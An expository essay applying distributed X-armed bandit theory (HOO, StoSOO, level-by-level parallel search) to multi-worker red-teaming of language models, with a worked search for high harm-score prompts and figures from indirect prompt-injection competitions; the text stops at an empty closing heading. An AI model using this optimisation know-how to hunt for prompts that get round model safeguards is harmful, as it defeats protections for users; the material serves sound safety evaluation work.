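# Parallel optimistic search for worst-case prompts: what distributed X-armed bandit theory does and does not support in multi-worker red-teaming

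## Red-teaming as a search for the worst prompt

Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses before a malicious attacker does. The glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines the AI version as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that red teams often search for inputs that induce undesirable behaviour. For a language model, the input is a prompt, so red-teaming the model is largely a search for prompts that elicit harmful responses.

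*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes red-teaming as a pillar of AI risk assessment but notes that red teams sometimes miss vulnerabilities. A red team that finds nothing reports the same result whether the model is safe or the search was poor. A guarantee on how close the search came to the worst prompt would help distinguish the two cases. Bandit theory, a branch of statistics and machine learning, provides such guarantees, including some for several searchers working in parallel, but they rest on assumptions that may not hold for prompts.

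### One query, step by step

A worker, either a person or a program, writes a prompt $x$ and sends it to the target model, the language model under test. A judge, either a person or another model, scores the target's response for harm, and the worker uses the score to decide what to try next. The query budget is the number of times the workers may go through this cycle. If each of $m$ workers makes $n$ queries, the team makes $mn$ queries in total.

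Most workers in published red-teaming are programs. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 190 of them automated and 38 manual. Some had a single prompting role, while others had separate roles for prompting, judging and reporting. Some set time limits, from thirty minutes to two weeks of work, and others fixed the number of queries. Judging ranged from a yes/no flag added afterward to a numeric score fed directly back into the attack loop. Petri (Parallel Exploration Tool for Risky Interactions), an open-source tool from Anthropic, uses an "auditor" model as the worker and a separate model as the judge. Anthropic has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

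Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, supply a convenient notation. They write the target as a function $L$ that turns a prompt into a response, given settings $\phi$ such as the temperature, which controls how much chance enters the model's choice of words. Their judge $J$ maps a response to 0 or 1. Because of that element of chance, the same prompt can draw a refusal on one try and a harmful answer on the next. The natural quantity to attach to a prompt is therefore an average, the harm score:

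$$f(x) = \mathbb{E}[J(L(x); x)]$$

With a yes/no judge, $f(x)$ is the probability of a harmful response. A prompt that draws a harmful response three times in ten has a harm score of 0.3, although any single query returns 0 or 1. With a numeric judge, $f(x)$ is the mean score after rescaling to run from 0 to 1.

The settings are part of this definition. On a set of 100 harmful prompts, Chouldechova and colleagues found that raising the temperature left the average success probability mostly flat, except at the highest temperatures, but greatly spread out the probabilities of individual prompts. A red team wants to know whether a response violates some real criterion, which an expert could apply and which Chouldechova and colleagues call the "oracle". During the search, it has only the judge $J$, which is often a highly imperfect version of that criterion.

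### Slot machines, then a dial

The theory began with the problem of a gambler who has a limited number of pulls on a row of slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", each with its own unknown average payout. Each machine is called an arm, and choosing which arms to pull is called a bandit problem.

Suppose machines A, B and C pay one coin with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6. After ten pulls of each, the observed average for B or C has a standard deviation of about 0.16, which is larger than the 0.1 difference between their payout probabilities, and B looks better than C roughly one time in four. After 400 pulls of each, the standard deviation falls to 0.025, and the gambler will seldom confuse the two.

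We can score the gambler in two ways. Cumulative regret adds up, over all pulls, how much less the chosen machine pays on average than the best one. Loss, also called simple regret, depends only on the final recommendation. If $f^*$ is the highest average payout and $x_n$ is the machine the gambler names after $n$ pulls, the loss is $f^* - f(x_n)$. The two measures can rank gamblers differently. A gambler who spends 90 pulls on B and then names B has a cumulative regret of 9 and a loss of 0.1. One who gives each machine 30 pulls and names the best performer has a cumulative regret of 15, since 30 pulls fall short by 0.4 each and another 30 by 0.1 each. But this gambler names C nearly four times in five, for an expected loss of about 0.02.

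*Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits* (Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz, 2008) explains when to use each measure. In a trial of treatments for a severe disease, the patients in the trial suffer from every wrong choice, so cumulative regret matters. A cosmetics firm can compare formulas for a cream before it sells any, so only the formula it ends up selling matters. Red-teaming looks much more like the cosmetics test. A query uses the same resources whether the response is harmful or harmless, and the developers need the prompt the team hands over at the end.

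The choice of measure also changes how one should search. Bubeck and colleagues proved that, with three or more arms and yes/no rewards, the smaller the cumulative regret a strategy guarantees, the larger the loss it must risk under some ordering of the arms. A strategy that quickly concentrates on arms with high rewards so far learns too little about the others. This result applies to long searches, and they also show that such a strategy can still achieve a lower loss than its alternatives when the number of pulls is small or moderate.

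Now the row of machines becomes a dial that can take any value between 0 and 1, and each setting is an arm with its own average payout. The gambler can't try every setting even once. If the payout could change arbitrarily from one setting to the next, the best setting might be an isolated spike that a thousand readings elsewhere would not reveal. But if the gambler knows that the payout falls by no more than the distance from the best setting, he can divide the dial into 100 equal intervals and test the centre of each. One centre must lie within 0.005 of the best setting, so, ignoring noise, the best of the 100 has a loss of at most 0.005.

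This is the X-armed bandit problem, in which $X$ can be almost any set of options and the aim is to choose options where an unknown function $f$ is high, using noisy evaluations of $f$. *X-Armed Bandits* (Bubeck, Munos and colleagues, 2010) notes that with uncountably many arms and no assumption about $f$, no strategy can succeed on every problem. Some knowledge of how $f$ behaves near its maximum has to come from outside the data.

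Prompts are discrete, and there are finitely many of any given length, but there are too many to test them all. A vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces yields about $10^{94}$ prompts of twenty pieces each. People also decide which prompts to search. Feffer and colleagues kept the attacking model and its algorithm fixed over 22,500 attacks, varied the instructions, and found that properties of the instructions predicted the success rate. So $f^*$ should mean the worst prompt within the set the workers are prepared to search, which may be much smaller than the set of prompts a user could type.

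Earlier work has treated red-teaming as optimisation. *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* (Lee et al., 2023) used past scores to predict which prompt to try next. Its method had access only to the target's outputs and worked within a query limit, which was 20,000 in one experiment. *Red-Bandit* (2025) applies bandit methods, with each arm an attack style from a short list. An X-armed bandit would instead search the space of prompts itself.

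### Many workers at once

Parallel red-teaming is already routine, and the best-documented case is a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan. Participants attacked AI agents by indirect prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material the agent reads while doing a task for someone else. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, helped analyse the data. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that more than 400 participants made more than 250,000 attempts against 13 leading models, and that at least one attack succeeded against each model.

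*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 8,648 successes in 271,588 attempts by 464 participants, a success rate of 3.2% and about 585 attempts per person. In each attempt, a participant tried an attack and saw the agent's response. Participants then chose 67,634 attacks to submit for judging. For most of the 41 scenarios, judging combined a programmatic check that the agent had taken the harmful action with a model's score, from 0 to 10, for the agent's visible reply.

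Success rates by model ran from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates are averages over the attacks people happened to try, so they are very weak evidence about $f^*$. When Dziemian and colleagues reran a sample of the successful attacks on the models they had originally beaten, some failed the second time, as expected if success is probabilistic. But at least half of the reruns succeeded for the Claude and GPT models, which had the lowest success rates in the competition, so a model with a 0.5% average success rate can still have prompts with a harm score of 0.5 or more.

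The competition was a parallel but loosely organised search. Participants competed for a $40,000 prize pool and moved freely between scenarios and models, whose names the organisers had hidden. Effort was uneven, and Dziemian and colleagues think that a few skilled people disproportionately influenced the results. Before analysis, they removed exact repeats of an attack on the same model and scenario. This makes sense for counting distinct attacks, but a bandit analysis would use those repeats to estimate $f(x)$.

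The format is still in use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, lists further rounds up to August 2026. In October, Kahn's *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (2026) reported a new version with $300,000 in prizes. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* counts 19 public competitions and 8.5 million red-teaming conversations. At that volume, even a modest gain from better coordination would be worthwhile.

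### The argument for coordinated search

*A Parallel algorithm for X-Armed bandits* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2015) proves that, under certain conditions, $m$ cooperating searchers can reach a given loss with each doing $1/m$ of the evaluations that one searcher would need alone. If one worker needed 160,000 queries, sixteen would need about 10,000 each. The total number of queries stays the same, but the search finishes sooner because each worker runs fewer of them. Applying this argument to red-teaming depends on six premises.

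- P1. The goal is the prompt with the highest mean harm score, so the right measure of a search is its loss, $f^* - f(x)$ for the prompt $x$ it returns.
- P2. The workers have a covering tree for the prompts: a scheme, fixed in advance, that splits the whole set into two cells, each of those into two smaller cells, and so on down. Each cell has a representative prompt, and the workers can send any of these to the target and get a score.
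- P3. Near its maximum, $f$ falls no faster than a known rate. In the cell at depth $h$ that contains the worst prompt, no prompt scores more than $\nu_1\rho^h$ below $f^*$, and the workers know the constants $\nu_1 > 0$ and $\rho$, which lies between 0 and 1. With $\nu_1 = 1$ and $\rho = 1/2$, every prompt in that cell at depth 5 is within 1/32, or about 0.03, of the worst.
- P4. Few regions are nearly as bad as the worst one. The number of separate regions scoring within $\varepsilon$ of $f^*$ grows no faster than $\varepsilon^{-d}$ as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, where $d$, the near-optimality dimension, is small. If $d = 0$ the number stays bounded; if $d = 2$ it can quadruple each time $\varepsilon$ halves.
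- P5. The noise is well behaved. Every score lies between 0 and 1 and averages out to $f(x)$, one score does not influence another, and $f$ itself stays put for the whole search.
- P6. The workers are interchangeable, so that a prompt has the same harm score whoever sends it, and they share their results at every level of the tree before anyone goes deeper.

Conclusion: to reach a given loss, each of $m$ workers needs about $1/m$ of the queries that one worker would need alone.

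P1 is a decision about what red-teaming is for, and no theorem can settle it. Lee and colleagues chose a different goal. They wanted as many different failures as possible, so a search that returned one terrible prompt would have done badly by their measure. A mean can also hide rare but severe responses. The other five premises restate Chen and colleagues' set-up and assumptions in red-teaming terms.

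If P3 fails, the search could miss the worst prompt, because workers rely on P3 when they discard cells and might discard the one that contains it. P4 affects how long the search takes. If $d$ is large, the search slows down for one worker and for a hundred cooperating workers, so it can become too slow to be practical even if the ratio of $1/m$ still holds. If P6 fails because workers do not share their results, a single worker can still search well, but there is no longer a reason to expect the speed-up.

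Nobody developed this theory for language models. Chen and colleagues mention ranking documents for search engines and planning in sequential decision problems. Bubeck and colleagues, in the 2010 paper, list pricing a new product, setting the power of a wireless transmitter and tuning the temperature of a chemical reaction. Prices and temperatures have a natural order, and a chemist has good reason to expect similar yields at 70 and 71 degrees. A set of prompts has no such order until somebody imposes one, and changing a single word can turn a refusal into an answer.

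## How one worker searches: covering trees and optimism

Once the prompts are sorted into the nested cells that P2 requires, a single worker must still choose which cell to try with each query. One well-studied rule is hierarchical optimistic optimization (HOO), which Bubeck and colleagues introduced in *X-Armed Bandits*. It is designed to estimate $f$ precisely near its maximum and only roughly elsewhere.

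The search is "optimistic" because the worker calculates the highest harm score each cell could plausibly contain, given the results so far, and queries the cell where this figure is highest. The worker finds a very harmful prompt if the figure is right, but if it is too high, the new scores lower it and the worker moves to another cell.

### From the root to a new cell

The worker needs the covering tree and the two smoothness constants, $\nu_1$ and $\rho$, before the first query. The root of the tree is the whole set of prompts, and each cell splits into two children. On the dial from the previous section, the cells at depth 1 are halves, those at depth 2 are quarters, and those at depth $h$ have width $2^{-h}$. If the payout falls by no more than the distance from the best setting, $\nu_1 = 1$ and $\rho = 1/2$ are valid.

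Each query then follows the same routine:

1. Start at the root and move to whichever child has the higher B-value, which is an upper estimate of the best harm score in that cell. Toss a coin if they tie.
2. Keep going down until you reach a cell that is not yet part of the explored tree. Such a cell has an infinite B-value, so it always beats a sibling that you have already visited.
3. Send the target any prompt from this cell and record the score.
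4. Update the number of queries and the mean score for the new cell and for every cell on the path that led to it.
5. Recalculate the B-values, working from the bottom of the tree to the top.

The first few queries on the dial illustrate the routine. Suppose the judge returns yes or no, the worker always tries the centre of a cell, and the first coin toss gives the left half.

| Query | Setting tried | Score | B-value of left half afterwards | B-value of right half afterwards |
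|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 | infinite |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.68 | 2.68 |
| 3 | 0.625 | 0 | 1.98 | 2.05 |
| 4 | 0.875 | 0 | 2.17 | 1.79 |

After the success at 0.75, the next two queries go to the right half. Both fail, so the fifth query goes to the left. From the second query onward, every B-value in the table is above 1, the highest possible harm score, so the B-values do not yet limit how high $f$ can be. The search can still use their order to choose where to query next.

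In its basic form, HOO opens a new cell with every query and never directly queries the same cell twice. A larger cell's mean score averages the results from all the prompts tried inside it. A human red-teamer who gets one harmful response might send the same prompt again to see whether it was a fluke. A worker following HOO tries similar prompts instead, which is a good check only if similar prompts have similar harm scores.

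### The U-value and the B-value

Take a cell at depth $h$ that has received $T$ of the $n$ queries made so far, with a mean score of $\hat\mu$. Its U-value is

$$U = \hat\mu + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{T}} + \nu_1\rho^h$$

The second term allows for bad luck, since a cell full of harmful prompts may still have a low mean after a few queries if the target happened to refuse. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of bounded quantities, implies that the mean of $T$ scores falls below its expected value by at least this term with probability at most $n^{-4}$. The term shrinks as the cell receives more queries.

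The third term is needed because the cell may contain the worst prompt even if the worker has tried only milder ones there. Under P3, those prompts fall short of $f^*$ by at most $\nu_1\rho^h$, so adding this amount to the mean makes up for the largest possible shortfall.

With both allowances, the U-value of a cell containing the worst prompt is below $f^*$ with probability at most $n^{-3}$, so the worker will very rarely underrate such a cell.

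The B-value tightens this estimate by using what the worker has learned further down the tree:

$$B = \min\{U,\ \max(B_{\text{left}}, B_{\text{right}})\}$$

The best prompt in a cell must be in one of its two children, so the larger of the children's B-values is a second upper estimate for the parent. The worker keeps the lower of the parent's two upper estimates.

Now consider a choice between two sibling cells at depth 3, after 10,000 queries, with $\nu_1 = 1$ and $\rho = 1/2$. The first has a mean of 0.30 from 2,000 queries, and the second has a mean of 0.15 from 200. Their U-values are

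$$0.30 + 0.096 + 0.125 \approx 0.52$$

$$0.15 + 0.303 + 0.125 \approx 0.58$$

The second cell looks half as harmful as the first, but the worker explores it first because so much less is known about it.

The B-values make the difference larger. Suppose the first cell's children have means of 0.32 from 1,500 queries and 0.24 from 500. Both have U-values of about 0.49, so the parent's B-value becomes 0.49 unless cells further down lower it again. The second cell's children have had only about 100 queries each, and their U-values are around 0.64, too high to lower their parent's figure of 0.58.

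If the second cell's mean stays at 0.15, its B-value will drop to 0.49 after about 180 more queries, and the worker will go back to the first cell. The second cell's U-value still rises with $\ln n$ while the worker is elsewhere, by about 0.03 as the total grows from 10,000 queries to 100,000, so the worker can eventually return to it.

Leaving out the third term gives a rule much like UCT, an older tree-search method that has worked well in programs that play Go. Bubeck and colleagues point out that this amounts to assuming that $f$ is flat near its maximum. A worker using this rule can settle on a good region and miss the best one for a very long time, possibly forever.

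To illustrate HOO, they ran it for 10,000 rounds on the curve $f(x) = \frac{1}{2}(\sin 13x \sin 27x + 1)$, with yes/no rewards, $\nu_1 = 1$ and $\rho = 1/2$. The resulting tree is deep where $f$ is close to its maximum and shallow elsewhere. Valko, Carpentier and Munos (2013) used the same curve in *Stochastic Simultaneous Optimistic Optimization* and give its maximum as about 0.976, near $x = 0.868$.

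These constants violate P3. The depth-4 cell from 0.8125 to 0.875 contains the maximum, but $f$ is only about 0.48 at the cell's left edge, which is 0.5 below the maximum. P3 with these constants allows a drop of only 1/16. The search still concentrated on the right places, so a worker can succeed with the wrong constants, but without any guarantee. For this curve, $\nu_1 = 12$ would be safe, but the third term would then be 1.5 at depth 3, more than the entire range of possible scores, and the worker would spread many more queries over poor regions before narrowing the search.

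### How many cells are worth searching

How quickly the search narrows depends on how many cells are hard to tell apart from the best one. The near-optimality dimension $d$ measures this. Valko (2016), in *Bandits on Graphs and Structures*, defines it directly in terms of the tree. Let $N_h(\varepsilon)$ be the number of cells at depth $h$ whose highest harm score is within $\varepsilon$ of $f^*$. Then $d$ is the smallest exponent (strictly, the infimum of the exponents $d' \geq 0$) for which some constant $C$ satisfies

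$$N_h(2\nu_1\rho^h) \leq C\rho^{-d'h} \quad \text{at every depth } h$$

Cells at depth $h$ can resolve differences in harm score down to $\nu_1\rho^h$. Each time the worker goes deep enough to halve this limit, the number of cells still in contention can grow by a factor of $2^d$.

Bubeck and colleagues had earlier defined $d$ without counting cells. They use a dissimilarity, a function $\ell(x, y)$ that measures how different two options are. Let $M(\varepsilon)$ be the largest number of non-overlapping balls of radius $\varepsilon$ that fit inside the set of options scoring within $c\varepsilon$ of $f^*$, where $c$ is a constant that depends on the shape of the cells. Their $d$ is the exponent at which $M(\varepsilon)$ grows as $\varepsilon$ shrinks:

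$$d = \limsup_{\varepsilon \to 0} \frac{\ln M(\varepsilon)}{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}$$

or 0 if the right-hand side is negative.

Valko prefers to count cells because the difficulty of a search depends on the tree as well as on $f$. At the extreme, the first split could put the best option in one cell and everything else in the other, which would make the problem trivial for any $f$. Nobody could build that tree without already knowing the answer, but a red team that sorts its prompts well can face a smaller $d$ than one that sorts them badly, even with the same target model and judge.

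The worker's assumptions about $f$ also matter. Suppose each option is a point described by $D$ numbers, and $f$ falls from a single maximum in proportion to distance$^\alpha$. The worker doesn't know $\alpha$ and sets the constants as if $f$ fell like distance$^\beta$, with $\beta \leq \alpha$. A smaller exponent allows a bigger drop at short distances, so underestimating $\alpha$ is the cautious error.

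To resolve differences of $\varepsilon$ under this assumption, the worker needs cells with sides of about $\varepsilon^{1/\beta}$. The options that really are within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum fill a ball with a radius of about $\varepsilon^{1/\alpha}$. Ignoring constants, the number of cells needed to cover the ball is

$$\left(\frac{\varepsilon^{1/\alpha}}{\varepsilon^{1/\beta}}\right)^D = \varepsilon^{-D(1/\beta - 1/\alpha)}$$

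so $d = D(1/\beta - 1/\alpha)$.

With $D = 10$, $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, this gives $d = 5$. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the cells have sides of 0.01 and the ball has a radius of 0.1. The radius is ten cell widths, so in ten dimensions about $10^{10}$ cells are in contention. If $\beta = 2$ were known to be correct, a worker could use cells with sides of 0.1, and the number in contention would not grow as $\varepsilon$ shrank.

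Guessing too high, with $\beta > \alpha$, is worse. The assumption is then false, and Bubeck and colleagues can give no guarantee.

A function can be jagged and still have $d = 0$. Valko and colleagues' "garland" curve has sharp cusps and falls away from its maximum as the square root of distance. Because it falls at the same rate throughout the neighbourhood of the maximum, $d = 0$ for a worker who assumes $\beta = 1/2$.

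Their harder example is a function that oscillates between two curves, faster and faster as it nears its maximum. One curve falls like the square of the distance from the maximum, and the other falls like the square root. To be safe, the worker has to assume the steeper fall, $\beta = 1/2$. But the near-optimal points are spread as widely as if $\alpha$ were 2, and no power of distance gives a $d$ below 3/2. Harm scores would behave similarly if some small edits to the worst prompt barely changed its score while others, equally small, made the target refuse.

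### What a smaller loss costs

Bubeck and colleagues prove their main guarantee for cumulative regret and then convert it to loss. The worker picks one of the $n$ queried prompts at random and hands it over. Its expected loss is the expected cumulative regret divided by $n$, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}[f^* - f(x_n)] \leq \kappa\left(\frac{\ln n}{n}\right)^{1/(d'+2)}$$

for any $d' > d$ and some constant $\kappa$. Up to logarithmic factors, the loss shrinks like $n^{-1/(d+2)}$. A red team would never choose its final prompt at random. The result holds even for this crude choice because, in a long search, most of the queries go to prompts that are nearly as harmful as the worst one.

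Halving the loss takes $2^{d+2}$ times as many queries, which is 4 times as many if $d = 0$ and 128 times if $d = 5$. Suppose a worker reaches a loss of 0.2 after 1,000 queries. With $d = 0$, a loss of 0.1 takes about 4,000 queries and a loss of 0.05 about 16,000. With $d = 5$, the same losses take 128,000 and 16.4 million queries, the latter nearly twice the number of conversations in all of Gray Swan's public competitions.

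The exponent $d + 2$ comes from multiplying the number of queries per cell by the number of cells. Detecting a difference of $\varepsilon$ through the noise takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ queries per cell, and there are about $\varepsilon^{-d}$ cells to compare, so the total is about $\varepsilon^{-(d+2)}$ queries.

The proof begins by limiting the queries that a bad cell can attract. Suppose that the best prompt in a cell at depth $h$ scores $\Delta$ below $f^*$, where $\Delta$ is greater than $\nu_1\rho^h$. The worker enters this cell only if its U-value is above $f^*$ or if the U-value of some cell containing the worst prompt has fallen to $f^*$ or below. The second event is very rare, and the first becomes very unlikely once the cell has received enough queries. The expected number of visits is at most

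$$\frac{8\ln n}{(\Delta - \nu_1\rho^h)^2} + 4$$

For example, again with $\nu_1 = 1$ and $\rho = 1/2$, a depth-3 cell whose best prompt scores 0.5 below the maximum receives at most about 530 of the first 10,000 queries in expectation.

Next, the proof bounds the number of cells in contention at depth $h$ by a constant times $\rho^{-d'h}$. Each of these cells has two children, and any child that drops out of contention receives on the order of $\rho^{-2h}\ln n$ queries, each of which scores about $\rho^h$ below the maximum. Multiplying these together gives a cumulative regret of about $\rho^{-h(d'+1)}\ln n$ at that depth. The cells in contention add little regret, since each receives only one query of its own.

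Finally, choose a cut-off depth $H$. Queries in or below the cells still in contention at that depth lose at most $4\nu_1\rho^H$ each, and there are no more than $n$ of them. The total cumulative regret is therefore on the order of

$$n\rho^H + \rho^{-H(d'+1)}\ln n$$

A deeper cut-off shrinks the first term and increases the second. They balance when $\rho^H$ is about $(\ln n / n)^{1/(d'+2)}$, and dividing the total by $n$ gives the rate for the loss.

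The rate leaves out constants that can be enormous. Bubeck and colleagues work them out for a smooth peak, $f(x) = 1 - \|x\|^2$, where $\|x\|$ is the largest of the $D$ coordinates in absolute value. If the worker knows how smooth the peak is, $d = 0$ for every $D$, but the constant grows exponentially with $D$. They consider this natural because the worker has to explore the whole $D$-dimensional space before closing in on the peak.

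With $D = 10$, their formula gives an upper bound on the loss that stays above 1, and is therefore uninformative, until $n$ reaches about $5 \times 10^{17}$. Even with $D = 1$, the bound is uninformative until about $6 \times 10^8$ queries. HOO had concentrated on the best parts of the sine curve after 10,000 queries, so the bound must be very loose in easy cases. A red team could use the theorem to estimate how the number of queries it needs would grow as it aimed for a smaller loss, but not to set a query budget in the first place.

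Running HOO takes little computation by comparison. Recalculating every cell after every query takes total time proportional to $n^2$. If the worker knows the budget in advance, a truncated version reduces this to about $n \ln n$ by limiting the depth of the tree. With 10,000 queries, $\nu_1 = 1$ and $\rho = 1/2$, the limit is depth 7, where the third term of the U-value is below 0.01. The worker can query cells at this depth more than once.

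### An extra assumption in the proof

P3 restricts only the cells that contain the worst prompt. The proof for HOO also restricts other cells. If a cell at depth $h$ contains a prompt within $2\nu_1\rho^h$ of $f^*$, then every prompt in that cell must be within $4\nu_1\rho^h$ of $f^*$. At depths where these bounds are small enough, no cell anywhere in the tree can contain both a nearly worst prompt and prompts the target reliably refuses.

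Valko gave HOO's loss bound under P3 alone. Three years later, in *General parallel optimization without a metric*, Shang, Kaufmann and Valko (2019) reported that a key step of the proof fails without the extra restriction. They wrote that it was an open question whether HOO achieves the same rate under P3 alone.

They did prove the rate under P3 for a related algorithm, the high-confidence tree (HCT). HCT assigns one representative prompt to each cell, and the worker repeats it until the allowance for noise is about as small as $\nu_1\rho^h$ before splitting the cell. With $\rho = 1/2$, a cell requires about four times as many repeats as a cell one level above it. This keeps the depth of the tree to the order of $\ln n$, whereas the depth of an HOO tree can grow in proportion to $n$.

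Shang's *Hierarchical Bandits for "Black Box" Optimization* compared the two algorithms in simulations on six test functions, with ten runs of 5,000 evaluations for each. HOO had the lower average regret in most cases, despite its weaker guarantee. The functions had only one or two dimensions, so the results are weak evidence about which algorithm would do better on prompts.

### The limit for any method

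No algorithm can do much better than HOO in the worst case. Bubeck and colleagues consider metric spaces, where $\ell$ is a true distance, in which the number of non-overlapping balls of radius $\varepsilon$ grows at least as fast as $\varepsilon^{-D}$. In these spaces, every search strategy has cumulative regret at least on the order of $n^{(D+1)/(D+2)}$ on some function that satisfies HOO's assumptions. HOO's guarantee over all such functions matches this lower bound up to a logarithmic factor.

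The proof uses functions that equal 1/2 everywhere except in one small ball, where they rise to a peak of $1/2 + \eta$. There are about $\eta^{-D}$ places where the ball could be, and checking each one takes about $1/\eta^2$ queries. The theorem is about cumulative regret, but the same functions also limit how small the loss can be, because a worker that has not found the ball will usually return a prompt with a loss of $\eta$. If $D = 10$, halving $\eta$ multiplies the number of queries by 4,096.

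A target model that refuses almost everything but has one narrow weakness would be close to this worst case. Its harm score in the flat region would be near 0 instead of 1/2, so a single harmful response would be much stronger evidence that the worker had found the weakness, but there would be just as many places to look. HOO can beat the worst-case rate only when $d$ is smaller than $D$, which requires scores away from the maximum to help the worker rule places out.

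### Zooming and StoSOO

The zooming algorithm, from Kleinberg, Slivkins and Upfal's *Multi-Armed Bandits in Metric Spaces* (2008), concentrated queries in promising parts of a general space before HOO did. The worker keeps a set of active points instead of a fixed tree, and uses an "oracle", a procedure that finds any point the active ones do not yet cover. Cumulative regret after $t$ queries grows like $t^{(d+1)/(d+2)}$, where $d$ is the "zooming dimension". Bubeck and colleagues note that the zooming dimension equals the near-optimality dimension in metric spaces, so the two algorithms have essentially the same guarantee when HOO's assumptions hold.

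A later paper, *Bandits and Experts in Metric Spaces* (2013), contrasts the zooming dimension with the covering dimension, which describes the size of the whole space. It includes examples where the covering dimension is $d$ but the zooming dimension is only $d/2$ or 0. The ten-dimensional example above shows the same kind of reduction, with a near-optimality dimension of 5.

For prompts, the oracle would have to produce a prompt unlike any already tried, which could itself be a difficult search. HOO avoids this by fixing the tree in advance, but it requires slightly stronger assumptions about $f$. Chen and colleagues point out that it also works without a known budget, so the worker can stop at any time.

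Valko and colleagues' StoSOO (Stochastic Simultaneous Optimistic Optimization) needs a tree but not $\nu_1$ or $\rho$. The worker repeatedly goes through the tree from top to bottom, considering the unsplit cell with the highest value at each depth. A cell's value is its mean plus an allowance for noise, with no smoothness term. If this value is at least as high as that of every cell split earlier in the same pass, the worker either queries the cell's representative prompt again or, after $k$ queries, splits the cell. Searching at every depth makes up for not knowing which depth the smoothness of $f$ would favour. The recommended setting is $k = n/\ln^3 n$, which is about 13 queries per prompt for a budget of $n = 10{,}000$ queries.

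When $d = 0$ and the cells shrink exponentially with depth, StoSOO's expected loss is on the order of $\ln^2 n/\sqrt{n}$. This matches that of a perfectly tuned HOO up to logarithmic factors, but the proof requires a budget that may be exponentially large in the constant $C$. Valko and colleagues left $d > 0$ to future work. Grill, Valko and Munos (2015) later addressed it in *Black-box optimization of noisy functions with unknown smoothness* by running several copies of HOO with different constants.

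All of these methods assume one worker who sees each score before choosing the next prompt. If two workers shared an HOO tree and started from the root at the same time, they would follow the same B-values down, barring ties, and reach the same new cell or sibling cells.

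## The algorithm for m workers and its speed-up

Two workers sharing an HOO tree interfere with each other because every choice depends on B-values computed from all earlier queries. *Array-Based Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2025) calls tree search "fundamentally sequential" for the same reason.

Workers that took turns and shared every score would make the same choices as one worker and finish no sooner. If they all queried at once and then shared, each would choose without the others' latest scores. Chen and colleagues accept that sharing after every step could make $m$ workers $m$ times faster, but they consider that much communication excessive. With less sharing, workers going down the tree cannot tell whether they are heading for the same cell.

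Game-playing programs have this problem too. *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) describes the usual workaround, called "virtual visits". When a process reaches a position, it adds a provisional visit to the position's visit count before the result is known, which makes the position less attractive to other processes. The paper notes that this works well in practice but comes with no guarantee about what the resulting tree estimates.

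The patch can work with little loss in performance. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) estimates that each doubling of the number of simultaneous searches in one tree lowered playing strength by 6.4 ± 4.7 Elo points. Running four searches at once cut match time by a factor of roughly five, and running sixteen cut it by a factor of roughly eleven. *AutoDiscovery* (2025), which uses tree search to choose scientific experiments, assigns each of the five top-ranked options to its own thread. It ran 500 experiments in about the same time as 100 run in sequence (eight hours), with no loss in the number of distinct surprising results.

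A red team could copy these methods, but they come with no proof that $m$ workers do as well as one worker with $m$ times as many queries. Chen and colleagues changed the order of the search to get such a proof.

### One level at a time

The algorithm's workers finish testing one depth of the covering tree before any of them goes deeper. The order of the queries within a depth doesn't affect the result, so the workers can make them all in parallel. They need to share results only when that depth is finished.

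The idea came from *Distributed Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Hillel, Koren and colleagues, 2013), which studied a finite set of slot machines. In each round, the players share the pulls evenly, pool the results and drop the machines that look worst, using a stricter standard than in the round before. In a tree, the workers also split every surviving cell in two, so the number of options can grow as well as shrink.

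At each depth $h$, the workers have a list of cells that might contain the worst prompt. Chen and colleagues call it the confidence set, $S_h$. The search begins with $S_0$, which holds only the root, and repeats these steps:

1. Every worker sends the representative prompt of every cell in $S_h$ to the target $T_h$ times and works out a mean score for each cell.
2. The workers broadcast their means. The average of the $m$ means for a cell is the team's estimate of that prompt's harm score.
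3. The team finds the highest estimate at this depth and splits every cell whose estimate is within $3\nu_1\rho^h$ of it. It drops the other cells for good.
4. The children of the split cells form $S_{h+1}$.

The search stops when each worker has made $n$ queries. The team then returns the prompt with the highest estimate at the deepest level it has finished.

The number of repeats is

$$T_h = \left\lceil \frac{1}{2m(\nu_1\rho^h)^2}\,\ln\frac{\pi^2(h+1)^2|S_h|}{3\delta} \right\rceil$$

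where $|S_h|$ is the number of cells in the list, $\delta$ is the probability of failure that the team will tolerate, and the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. Each cell receives $mT_h$ queries in total. As in HCT, this total roughly quadruples at each new depth when $\rho = 1/2$. (The pseudocode in the paper prints $T_0$ without the square on $\nu_1$ and without the rounding. The proof needs the formula above.)

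Going level by level loses little even with a single worker. Bartlett, Gabillon and Valko (2018) used the same order for one worker in *A simple parameter-free and adaptive approach to optimization*, because they had found that working at all depths at once was a bottleneck in StoSOO and related methods. They present SequOOL for exact scores and StroquOOL for noisy ones, and neither requires $\nu_1$ or $\rho$ as input. *Adaptive Partitioning Schemes for Optimistic Optimization* (2026) still builds on the bound for SequOOL.

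Chen and colleagues' workers need both constants, and a red team may have no good way to find them. Grill and colleagues' method for unknown constants, "parallel optimistic optimization", does not require multiple workers, because one worker could run all of its copies of HOO.

### From accurate estimates to a small loss

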